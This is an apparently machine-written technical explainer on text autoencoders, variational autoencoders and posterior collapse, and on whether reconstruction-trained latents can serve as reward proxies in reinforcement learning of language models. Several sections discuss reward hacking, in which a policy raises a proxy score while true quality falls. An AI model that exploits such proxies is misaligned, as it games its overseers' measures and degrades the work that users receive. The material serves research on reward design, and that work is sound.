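# What reconstruction-trained text representations encode and why it matters for reward proxies

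## Text autoencoders and reward proxies: the terms and the argument

A text autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together to reproduce text. The encoder turns a passage into a short numerical code, called the latent, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the passage from that code alone or nearly alone. Any large body of text can serve as training data without labels, because each passage is both the input and the correct answer. Researchers have used latents to generate new sentences, fill in missing words and give other language systems a head start in training.

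Latents also look useful for scoring responses in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve language models. The model writes a response, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. People can judge whether an answer is correct and helpful, but they are slow and expensive, so training usually relies on a reward proxy, a computable score that stands in for the quality the developers want. Latents are convenient for building a proxy because they have a fixed size however long the response is, take little compute to produce, and can be compared with simple arithmetic. Whether the resulting score tracks quality depends on what information the encoder kept. An encoder trained only to help reproduce text might record a response's length, opening words, vocabulary and style, but not that its answer is wrong.

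### From a sentence to a latent and back

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) includes the example sentence "i went to the store to buy some groceries". The system first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence has ten, counting the full stop. The encoder is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates an internal state after each. The latent, a vector z of fixed length, comes from the state after the last token.

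The decoder then works through the sentence one position at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the latent and on the tokens that came before. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, describe a common arrangement in which the latent is part of the decoder's input at every step, so that each prediction can draw on it. During training the earlier tokens are the true ones, whatever the decoder itself would have guessed. The reconstruction loss is the summed negative log-probability of the original tokens:

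loss(x) = −log p(x | z) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

If the decoder gives "groceries" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 nats to the loss; at 0.99 it adds 0.01. (A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.) After training, the decoder can generate text without the original. It picks a token, adds it to its next input, and repeats until it produces an end marker.

A plain autoencoder has no other components. It maps each sentence to a single point, and its loss does not constrain the space between points. Decoding from that space can therefore produce incoherent text. Bowman and colleagues encoded the groceries sentence and "horses are my favorite animal", then decoded points between the two latents. One result was "horses are to buy any animal". They concluded that plain autoencoders do not generally learn a smooth, interpretable set of sentence features.

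A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original text from a damaged copy in which words have been deleted, masked or shuffled. For example, given "i went the store to buy groceries some", it should output "i went to the store to buy some groceries". Copying the input no longer gives a perfect reconstruction, so the encoder has to use what the surviving words imply about the missing or misplaced ones.

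The variational autoencoder (VAE) changes the latent itself. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution q(z | x), usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and the decoder receives a random sample from it. Bowman and colleagues describe the result as a soft region of the latent space in place of a point. Left to the reconstruction loss alone, the encoder would shrink the variances to almost nothing and recover the plain autoencoder. The VAE therefore maximizes an objective with two terms:

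L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x), with z drawn from q(z | x)

The reconstruction term is the average log-probability of the original text given a sampled latent. The other term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. The inequality shows that the objective never exceeds the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the text, so increasing the objective raises a lower bound on that log-probability.

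For Gaussians the KL term has a closed form, ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²), where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 specifies a value quite precisely and adds about 3.8 nats. The average KL term over the data is called the rate, and it is an upper bound on the information that a sampled latent can carry about its input. A rate of 3 nats allows a latent to distinguish at most about twenty equally likely alternatives. Posterior collapse occurs when the rate falls to about zero and the decoder ignores the latent. Text VAEs with strong decoders are especially prone to it.

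### Autoencoders that rebuild something other than text

Some autoencoders in this literature rebuild a language model's activations instead of sentences. Activations are the vectors that the model computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each of these vectors as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled only afterwards, by inspection.

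A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also rebuilds activations, but its code is ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

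An activation comes from a model that has processed its context to predict what follows, and it may contain conclusions that aren't in the text. If an NLA's description reveals such a conclusion, that is evidence about the activation, but it doesn't show that an encoder trained to reproduce sentences would have kept the conclusion.

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes another variant. Its system compares two responses to a request and compresses the judge's written evaluation of them, which goes criterion by criterion. A latent that preserves a sentence such as "Response B correctly explains the code" contains a verdict on quality because the text already contained one.

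### Policies, proxies and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, written π. It defines a probability distribution over responses to any given prompt. J(π) is the policy's average reward. When a proxy is used, there are two such averages, one for the proxy and one for the quality it stands for, and one can rise while the other falls.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this possibility into a formal definition. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

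J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where the true reward is one point for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks that above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans, even though it omits the kitchen.

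Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. Nearly any proxy is therefore hackable in principle. They also stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking, since a training run may never come near the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

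*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability differently, relative to the base policy from which training starts. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and calls one hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as J(π*) < J(π_ref), where J is the true reward, and calls it less strict than the earlier definition. In an actual training run, reward hacking more simply means that the proxy rises while the quality it stands for falls.

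How the reward reaches the policy matters too. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt and a reward function scores each of them. Response i then receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Every token in the response shares this value. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for the rest, while a KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. (This divergence compares two language models. It has nothing to do with the prior over latents in a VAE.)

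Dividing by the standard deviation means that small differences in a proxy's scores can drive as large an update as wide ones, whatever caused them. Four responses that score 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 receive advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four responses that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 receive exactly the same advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias, in which a small standard deviation inflates the advantages for questions whose sampled answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

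### Four ways a latent can enter training

**Similarity to a reference response.** A reference response is a known good answer to the prompt. The encoder f maps the policy's response y and the reference y′ to vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, s = cos(f(y), f(y′)). *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) adds a cut-off τ to this reward. The reward is zero when s is at or below τ and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) when s is above it, so if τ is 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.5. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a stronger "parent" model generates the references, and a weaker "child" model is trained to produce similar responses. Both methods use a text embedding model as f, but the encoder of an autoencoder could be used instead.

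**A scoring head on the latent.** A small network g takes the latent as input and outputs a score. It is trained on pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other, using the loss −log σ(g(z_chosen) − g(z_rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) advocates reward models of this type because they have few parameters and use embeddings that a language model already produces when generating text. If the encoder is frozen, the head can only reweight what the latent already contains. If the encoder is trained along with the head, the preference data also shapes the latent. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train both together in a system called InfoRM. Its objective resembles that of a VAE, with a Gaussian latent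 and a KL term, but it replaces reconstruction with predicting the preferred response.

Using negative reconstruction error as the reward requires neither references nor preference labels. In NLAs, the working example, the verbalizer is the policy, and each description receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖². Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained theirs with GRPO on groups of eight descriptions. This reward doesn't require readable English, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start the verbalizer from written summaries and add a KL penalty. With a text autoencoder, the policy would write the input rather than the code, as it does in an NLA, and the reward log p(y | z) would favour responses that the autoencoder can easily reconstruct.

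**Distance from normal responses as a penalty.** The latent can also serve as a brake on some other reward. Miao and colleagues collect latents of responses from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new response with latent z then has the Mahalanobis distance

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

and the policy trains on r − γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much normal responses vary along it. A shift of 1 counts as 10 where the usual standard deviation is 0.1, and as only 0.5 where it is 2.

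### The argument against latent rewards

The argument against rewarding a policy through a reconstruction-trained latent depends on the distinction between surface features and properties that require judging the content, such as correctness and helpfulness. Surface features are properties of the wording, such as length, vocabulary, word order, format or style. To test whether a latent contains either kind of property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict the property from the frozen latent.

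In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about reward scores in general. They argue that training compresses a rich human objective into a single number, that this number still reflects superficial traits such as verbosity, and that optimizing a policy against that number amplifies those traits. The argument about latents adds an earlier step, in which the encoder compresses the response itself. It runs as follows.

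1. Reconstruction favours surface features. The loss rewards the encoder for whatever helps the decoder predict the exact tokens, and the wording of a passage helps with that more than its merit does.
2. Latents trained this way therefore hold mostly surface features, because their capacity is limited and goes to what lowers the loss.
3. Correctness and helpfulness are absent from the latent, or so faint that a probe recovers them poorly.
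4. A reward computed from the latent inherits the imbalance. It can separate two responses only by differences that the latent records, so it separates them mainly by their surface.
5. Optimization exploits this. The policy moves towards responses with the rewarded surface, and the proxy rises while quality stalls or falls.

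## What the reconstruction loss rewards an encoder for keeping

The argument against latent rewards begins with the claim that reconstruction favours surface features. The loss is a sum with one term per token, so one can check how much of it depends on the part of a response that makes it right or wrong.

Suppose the solution to an arithmetic problem is 100 tokens long and ends in a single-digit answer, and that a decoder with no latent, which predicts each token from the previous ones, has a loss of about 2 nats per token, or 200 nats for the whole solution. If the decoder gives each of the ten possible final digits a probability of 0.1, the digit contributes −ln 0.1 = 2.3 nats, about 1% of the total. An encoder that stores everything except the digit removes about 99% of the loss, but the reconstructed solution still has the wrong answer nine times in ten.

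Both figures can vary. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) measured the entropy of reasoning text from the language model QwQ-32B and found averages between 1.03 and 1.27 bits per token, or 0.7 to 0.9 nats. At that entropy, the digit's share rises to about 3%. A small text autoencoder predicts text less well than a model of that size, so the digit's share would be lower.

The digit can add much less than 2.3 nats to the loss, because a decoder that has seen the working can often predict the answer. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) counts simple calculations such as "3 + 2 = 5" among the routine, low-loss tokens of reasoning text. Suppose the decoder assigns a probability of 0.95 to the digit that the working implies and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The implied digit then adds 0.05 nats, while a slip adds 5.2. When a text contains a slip,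 the loss therefore strongly rewards the encoder for recording the wrong digit. But if slips occur 5% of the time, as the decoder's probabilities imply, the digit adds an average of 0.31 nats, less than 0.2% of the total.

The same dilution occurs in training guardrails, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a model that writes long reasoning and formatting around a one-word label. An ordinary average over tokens would give the label very little weight in the loss, so the system averages the loss within each part of the output separately, which plain reconstruction does not do.

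### Small latents and large ones

The digit can be an efficient use of capacity even though it accounts for only a small share of the loss. If the decoder already makes the best possible use of the earlier tokens, a latent can lower the average loss by at most one nat for each nat of information it carries. An unpredictable digit reaches that limit, since storing it takes 2.3 nats and saves 2.3 nats. But the loss doesn't particularly reward an encoder with a rate of 3 nats for storing the digit rather than some of the other 198 nats' worth of text.

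When capacity is tight, the loss favours properties that affect many tokens, and the weaknesses of real decoders strengthen this effect. Suppose the solution belongs to one of twenty equally common topics, so that recording the topic takes 3 nats. An ideal decoder would soon infer the topic from the opening words, but a weaker one might fail to carry it forward. Recording the topic in the latent might then save 0.1 nats on each of 100 tokens, or 10 nats in total, whereas recording the digit saves only as many nats as it uses. Every decoder is weak early in training, so properties that affect many tokens also have an advantage then. These include style, format and vocabulary, but also topic, which isn't really a surface feature.

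*Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) examines xRAG, a system that compresses a passage into one vector for a language model to read. When the model wrote passages back out from their vectors, it mostly kept the general topic and lost numbers, dates and names. Only 28% of the named entities survived in passages from outside the training data. This only partly tests what the reconstruction loss rewards an encoder for keeping, because xRAG's encoder is a frozen retrieval model and the loss trains only a small "bridge" network between that encoder and the language model.

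An encoder with ample capacity can keep the digit without dropping anything else, so dropping it would add 2.3 nats to the loss with no offsetting gain. A single vector can hold a lot. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimized one input vector for each text directly, without an encoder, until a frozen language model reproduced the text. With Llama-3.1-8B they reached 1,568 tokens. The limit depended on how hard the text was to predict, and length mattered only through its effect on that difficulty. For this model, one vector removed about 4,900 bits of cross-entropy from passages of old novels and about 4,500 from random words. The model exactly reproduced texts whose total cross-entropy was below its threshold. A capacity of 4,900 bits is about 3,400 nats, which would fit the 200-nat solution about seventeen times.

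Ordinary encoders fall far short of this capacity. Kuratov and colleagues put their best lossless compression at roughly ten tokens per vector, so training may not produce an encoder that uses the available space. Almost perfect reconstruction can also hide a serious loss. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) examines vectors from which Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly when it received the true earlier tokens. When it had to rely on its own earlier predictions, it got 0.4% right, because the remaining errors fell on the first two tokens and threw off everything after them. An accuracy of 99% also doesn't show which token is missing, and in the arithmetic solution it could be the answer.

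### Four claims about what a latent contains

When people say that a latent does or doesn't "contain" correctness, they may mean any of four things:

- Correctness is present: some function of the latent, however complicated, predicts it better than chance.
- It is easy to read out: a small probe can do the predicting.
- It dominates distances: latents that differ in correctness lie further apart than latents that differ in other ways.
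- The decoder uses it: changing that part of the latent changes the text that comes out.

A scoring head works only if it can read correctness from the representation, and a similarity reward works only if correctness affects the distances between representations. A reward based on reconstruction error depends on what information the decoder uses.

A probe can read a property perfectly from a latent even when that property barely affects the distances between latents. Suppose a latent has fifty coordinates for style, each with variance 1, and one more that is +0.5 for correct responses and −0.5 for incorrect ones, with both equally common. A probe that checks the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but that coordinate has a variance of only 0.25, so it contributes 0.5% of the average squared distance between two random latents. If it doesn't help to predict tokens, the decoder may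 ignore it completely.

Trained networks show a similar imbalance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) and the later *Representation biases* (2025) examined networks that compute both simple and complex features. Simple features took up more of the variance in the representation, partly because networks tend to learn them earlier. Similarity measures and principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, can therefore overlook a feature the network relies on.

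For a plain autoencoder, the reconstruction loss doesn't determine the distances between latents. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) solved the linear case exactly and found that multiplying the latent by any invertible matrix leaves the loss unchanged, provided the decoder undoes it. For example, stretching the style coordinates a hundredfold would not change the loss but would alter nearly every cosine similarity. The distances that a similarity reward relies on therefore depend partly on incidental details of architecture and training. A VAE has less of this freedom because its KL term penalizes latents that are far from the prior.

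xRAG gives a real case of information that was present but unused. Łajewska and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and retrained the bridge, first on single sentences and then on passages with one vector per sentence. The share of cardinal numbers that survived reconstruction rose from 9% to 50%. The frozen vectors must have held many of those numbers all along.

Tarasov and colleagues found something like the reverse when they built vectors that reproduced a text perfectly. They put each vector in front of the same text and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell even though the model could still read the original words, and it collapsed almost entirely on tasks that required free generation. Blocking attention to the vector in the model's early layers restored performance. They concluded that such vectors can work by "brittle steering", which makes the model emit the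 right tokens without giving it content it can use for other tasks.

### Correctness depends on the prompt

The answer "7" is correct if the prompt was "What is 3 + 4?" and wrong if it was "What is 3 + 5?". An encoder that sees only the response can't tell these cases apart. Write Y for the response, C for whether it is correct and Z for the latent. Since Z depends on the prompt only through Y, the data processing inequality gives

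I(Z; C) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another. Suppose that right answers are spread evenly over the ten digits and that the policy's wrong answers are too. Then "7" is right exactly as often as "3", and I(Y; C) is zero. No encoder of the response alone could make correctness readable here, whatever its size or training objective. If a probe fails on bare answers, reconstruction isn't necessarily to blame.

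Longer responses contain more evidence of whether they are correct. "3 + 4 = 8" can be judged wrong without the prompt, and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shows which question it answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting the problem statement barely changed the scores that reward models gave to solutions, while altering numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them a lot. A response can therefore carry plenty of evidence about its own consistency, but a flawless solution to a different problem would look just as consistent. Even when the evidence is in the text, interpreting it may take knowledge. A latent that preserves every word of the sentence about Sydney satisfies the formal definition of presence, but a small probe still needs a source for the fact that the capital is Canberra.

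One remedy is to encode the prompt together with the response, so that the latent can hold at most the information about C that the two jointly provide. A reference response also supplies the missing information. In the digit example, neither the latent of "7" nor the latent of the reference answer gives any information about correctness on its own, but together they determine it, because the response is right if the digits match.

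The reward's accuracy then depends on how much weight the distance gives to the final digit. For latents of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity. Suppose that changing the final digit of a solution adds 0.02 to the squared distance and that rephrasing the working adds 0.2. A wrong solution that copies the reference's wording scores 0.99 and a right solution in other words scores 0.90, so the reward ranks the wrong solution higher even though both latents encode the digit.

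Established similarity scores can be this lenient. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) had language models rebuild articles from damaged copies and compared the results with the originals using BERTScore, which matches the vectors a language model assigns to individual tokens. A fluent reconstruction could score above 0.8 while including named entities that were never in the source. BERTScore doesn't use an autoencoder's latent, so the size of the effect in those latents would have to be measured separately.

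### Balestriero and LeCun's experiments on images

The best-known evidence that reconstruction favours the wrong features comes from images. A linear autoencoder trained with squared error keeps the directions along which pixels vary most. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) computed these directions for TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, and made two filtered versions of it. One kept only the top directions, which together explain 90% of the pixel variance, and the other kept only the bottom directions, which explain 20%, so the two overlap slightly. A classifier trained and tested on each version reached 45% accuracy on the top directions and 55% on the bottom ones, although the top version looks far more like the original photographs.

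They also followed deep autoencoders through training. The networks learned the top directions first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly, so they learned the features most useful for recognizing objects last, long after the reconstructions looked good.

The mismatch between reconstruction and classification was small for images without backgrounds, even when the latent had only a fifth as many dimensions as the input. It grew with backgrounds, finer distinctions between classes and higher resolution. Given a large enough latent and enough training, an autoencoder could encode both the features useful for reconstruction and those useful for classification.

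Another experiment used pairs of autoencoders trained on a ten-class set of photographs. One autoencoder in each pair was also trained to classify the image from its latent. The two could reach the same reconstruction loss on both training and test images, yet classification accuracy at a given reconstruction loss ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A low reconstruction loss is therefore not evidence that a latent has useful features in accessible form, but adding them may barely worsen the reconstruction.

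### From pixels to tokens

Balestriero and LeCun left language to future work, and their theory doesn't transfer directly to text because it relies on squared error. Squared error weights a detail by its contribution to pixel variance, so a small, faint object counts for little even if it determines what the picture shows. Text models are trained with cross-entropy instead, which weights a token by how hard it is to predict. The loss on the unpredictable digit was 2.3 nats, slightly more than on an average token in the same solution. Names and numbers are often among the tokens with the highest loss, so cross-entropy doesn't give each one a low weight, as squared error does with a faint object. They rank low because there are so few of them that they add little to the total loss.

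Cross-entropy has a different limitation, in that it ignores meaning. If the original token is "7" and the decoder gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "seven" or to "8". The encoder therefore gains as much from preventing a harmless synonym as from preventing a wrong answer. This makes the premise that reconstruction favours surface features imprecise for text. The loss treats wording and content equally, but most responses contain far more wording to store.

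The nearest direct test on text comes from systems that compress a long passage into a few vectors so that a language model can answer questions about it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors*, compared two ways of pretraining such a compressor. Autoencoding trains the model to reproduce the passage from the vectors, while language modelling trains it to predict the text that follows the passage. They then fine-tuned every compressor on question answering. The table gives average F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, on the kinds of question used in fine-tuning. SAC is their own design and 500xCompressor is an earlier one.

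| Compressor and pretraining | 5× compression | 15× | 51× |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, language modelling | 63.63 | 54.95 | 46.37 |
| SAC, autoencoding | 56.55 | 49.93 | 43.95 |
| SAC, both | 62.04 | 51.73 | 44.69 |
| 500xCompressor, language modelling | 53.23 | 49.76 | 44.46 |
| 500xCompressor, both | 55.26 | 49.35 | 43.19 |

For SAC, autoencoding alone did clearly worse, and adding it to language modelling lowered the score at every ratio. For 500xCompressor, adding it helped at 5× and hurt at 51×, as one would expect if the two objectives compete for space only when space is short. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, adding autoencoding gave 500xCompressor tiny gains at all three ratios, and the penalty for SAC was largest at the middle ratio, so the pattern isn't consistent.

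Liu and colleagues suggest that reconstruction uses up capacity on tokens that no later question needs. They also found that the gradients of the two losses soon became nearly perpendicular, and took this as a sign of interference. Perpendicular gradients are weak evidence of interference, since a small step that improves one loss leaves the other almost unchanged. Competition for capacity seems the better explanation. The experiment measured whether a compressed representation keeps facts from a passage, which is easier than encoding whether a response is right.

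### Predicting representations instead of text

If reproducing every token is the problem, an encoder could be trained without a reconstruction loss. Joint-embedding methods train the encoder to produce similar latents for two altered views of the same input, and use some safeguard to keep it from mapping every input to the same point. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of the input and predicts the encoder's representation of the hidden part.

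Van Assel and colleagues compared reconstruction with joint embedding in linear models where they could control how strongly irrelevant features varied. Reconstruction was the safer choice when those features were weak, because it depended less on well-chosen alterations, but joint embedding was safer when they were strong. Experiments on photographs were consistent with this. As image corruption went from mild to severe, the accuracy of a reconstruction-trained encoder fell by an average of 25%, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding encoders.

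The advantage depends on altering only what is irrelevant, which is easy to get wrong with text. If one view of the arithmetic solution has its last digit masked, matching the two views trains the encoder to discard that digit. Paraphrases that preserve the answer would instead train it to discard the wording.

Predicting hidden parts of the input has a related problem. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, point out that a predictor trained with squared error does best by outputting the average of all plausible targets. For a patch of sky that average is still sky, but for a masked digit that could take any of ten values, it is a point between them that represents none of them. The encoder can then reduce the error by mapping all ten digits to the same point. A model that predicts tokens avoids this by giving each digit its own probability.

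They tested the idea by training a text JEPA and a BERT model, which predicts masked tokens, on the same 3 million sentences. A classifier on the frozen BERT representations reached 81.9% on film-review sentiment and 59.7% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another. On the JEPA representations it scored 50.0% and 33.3%, which is chance. In a separate run, the context became uninformative about the hidden part well before the representations collapsed, as their explanation predicts. Predicting representations doesn't always fail on text. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, reports that data2vec, which predicts representations rather than tokens, has competitive results on language, images and speech.

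Combining the two objectives is more stable, but it doesn't necessarily replace surface information with meaning. In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained one small encoder on masked tokens alone and another on masked tokens plus JEPA-style prediction. Probes for word identity did 5 to 9 points worse on the combined encoder, but results on meaning probes and most downstream tasks were about the same for both. Both encoders were weak, scoring only about 68% on sentiment, so a larger model might behave differently.

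LLM-JEPA keeps ordinary next-token prediction and adds a loss for predicting the representation of one view from another, such as a piece of code from its English description. The description and the code share what the program does but very little wording, so training on the pair teaches the encoder to ignore differences in wording, which reconstructing a single text does not. According to the survey, LLM-JEPA improved on standard fine-tuning for school mathematics problems and for writing database queries. *ER-JEPA* (2026) extends the method by replaying past training examples.

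## Posterior collapse, and what text VAEs store when it is prevented

Text VAEs often leave their latent unused, although the reasoning so far has assumed that an encoder uses all the capacity available. When Bowman and colleagues trained theirs in the straightforward way, nearly every run ended in posterior collapse, with a rate of zero. Several remedies now keep the rate above zero, but they control how much the encoder stores and have little effect on what it stores.

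### Why the decoder stops using the latent

When the decoder already uses the earlier tokens as well as possible, each nat of information in the latent lowers reconstruction loss by at most one nat, as with the digit in the arithmetic example. In a VAE, it also adds one nat to the KL term, so the total loss is no higher with an empty latent.

An autoregressive decoder comes close to this condition because it is a complete language model. It can represent any distribution over sentences without a latent, by predicting each token from the ones before it. Early image VAEs had much weaker decoders, which predicted each pixel independently given the latent. Any dependence between pixels had to come through the latent, so the decoder had to use it.

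Bowman and colleagues explain how training then reaches the collapsed state. At first the latent is mostly random noise, and their decoder, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), is sensitive to small disturbances of its internal state. So the quickest way to lower the loss is to give the latent little weight and learn common words and phrases. After that, changing the latent barely changes the reconstruction, so the encoder gets almost no gradient from the reconstruction term. The KL term still pushes every mean towards 0 and every standard deviation towards 1. Neither network can then improve much by changing slightly while the other stays fixed.

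In their experiments on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of newspaper text, the latent barely improved reconstruction when the decoder could see the earlier words. A plain recurrent language model had a test loss of 100 nats per sentence. Their best VAE had a reconstruction loss of 99 and a rate of 2, for a total of 101, so the latent added more in rate than it removed from the reconstruction loss. They then hid all the earlier words from the decoder. A language model without those words had a loss of 135, while the VAE's total was 125, including a rate of 15. The latent now lowered the reconstruction loss by 25 nats, more than it added in rate, because the decoder could no longer get the context from the earlier words.

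He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, traced collapse to the relative speed of the two networks. They started from another way of writing the VAE objective:

L(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

The true posterior p(z | x) gives the latents that could have led this decoder to produce the text x, weighted by plausibility. The encoder's q(z | x) approximates it, and the KL term measures the mismatch.

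At the start of training, the true posterior and the encoder's approximation of it are both close to the prior for every text. Maximizing log p(x) then pushes the decoder to link different latents to different texts, which moves the true posterior away from the prior. If the encoder lags behind, the gap between the two posteriors grows. Training can reduce this gap by moving the encoder towards the true posterior, or by changing the decoder so that the true posterior returns to the prior. In ordinary training, the decoder changes first. He et al. plotted both posteriors for 500 synthetic sequences, using a one-dimensional latent. The means of the true posteriors spread out while the encoder's means stayed near zero, and then the spread disappeared. The collapsed state is a local optimum, so training can stay there even when a better solution exists.

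### What each remedy guarantees

Bowman and colleagues introduced KL annealing, which multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. While the weight is low, the encoder can store information with little penalty. On the Penn Treebank, the rate rose sharply, dropped as the full penalty took effect, and then slowly recovered. But training ends with the original objective, so annealing does not guarantee a nonzero final rate. When He and colleagues used annealing alone, the final rate was 0.0 on both Yahoo questions and Yelp reviews.

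Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing some of its input words with a placeholder. This makes the latent more useful, but it doesn't set a minimum rate either.

Another option is to keep the weight on the KL term below 1 throughout. This does raise the rate, though some of the increase may carry no information about individual texts. The rate splits into two parts:

rate = I(X; Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

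where q(z) is the distribution of latents averaged over all texts. The first part is the information that a sampled latent carries about its text. The second measures how far the latents as a group have moved from the prior, which doesn't help to tell one text from another. He and colleagues report these averages, in nats:

| Training method | Yahoo: rate | Yahoo: estimated information | Yelp: rate | Yelp: estimated information |
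|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL annealing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL weight of 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| KL weight of 0.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Aggressive encoder training | 5.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The larger information estimates may be too low, because the estimator seems to have a ceiling. In the same paper's image experiments, the estimate stayed at about 3.9 nats while the rate ranged from 10 to 70. The identity still shows that a high rate alone doesn't prove the latent is informative.

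To fix the lag, He and colleagues propose aggressive encoder training. Before each decoder update, they update the encoder repeatedly, usually 30 to 100 times, until the objective stops improving. They return to ordinary training once the estimated information stops rising, typically within five epochs. Training took two to four times as long as for a standard VAE. It leaves the objective unchanged, and its success supports their diagnosis, but the method does not set a minimum rate. The overall benefit was also small. The VAE's loss was 328.2 nats on Yahoo, against 328.0 for a plain language model, and 356.9 on Yelp, against 358.1.

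Of the remedies, free bits comes closest to holding the rate at a chosen value. It replaces the KL term with max(KL, λ), where λ is a target in nats. Lowering the KL below λ doesn't reduce the loss, so the encoder can store up to λ nats without penalty. The original version divides this allowance equally among the latent's coordinates. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, let the coordinates share it, and in their tests on Yelp, targets of 2 and 8 nats produced rates of 2.27 and 8.12. They also point out that free bits doesn't control which information the encoder stores. An encoder could satisfy the objective by copying the opening words into the latent until the allowance ran out.

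Pooling replaces the LSTM encoder's final state with the largest value that each coordinate of the state reaches anywhere in the text. Bosc and Vincent found that LSTM encoders could still store information from particular positions, although pooling should favour information from the whole text. On Yelp, 70 of the 512 coordinates peaked at the same position in 80% of the reviews, and for 68 of them that position was the first word. These coordinates worked as memory slots for the opening, which a decoder that tracks position could read back.

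### Collapse in VAEs built on large language models

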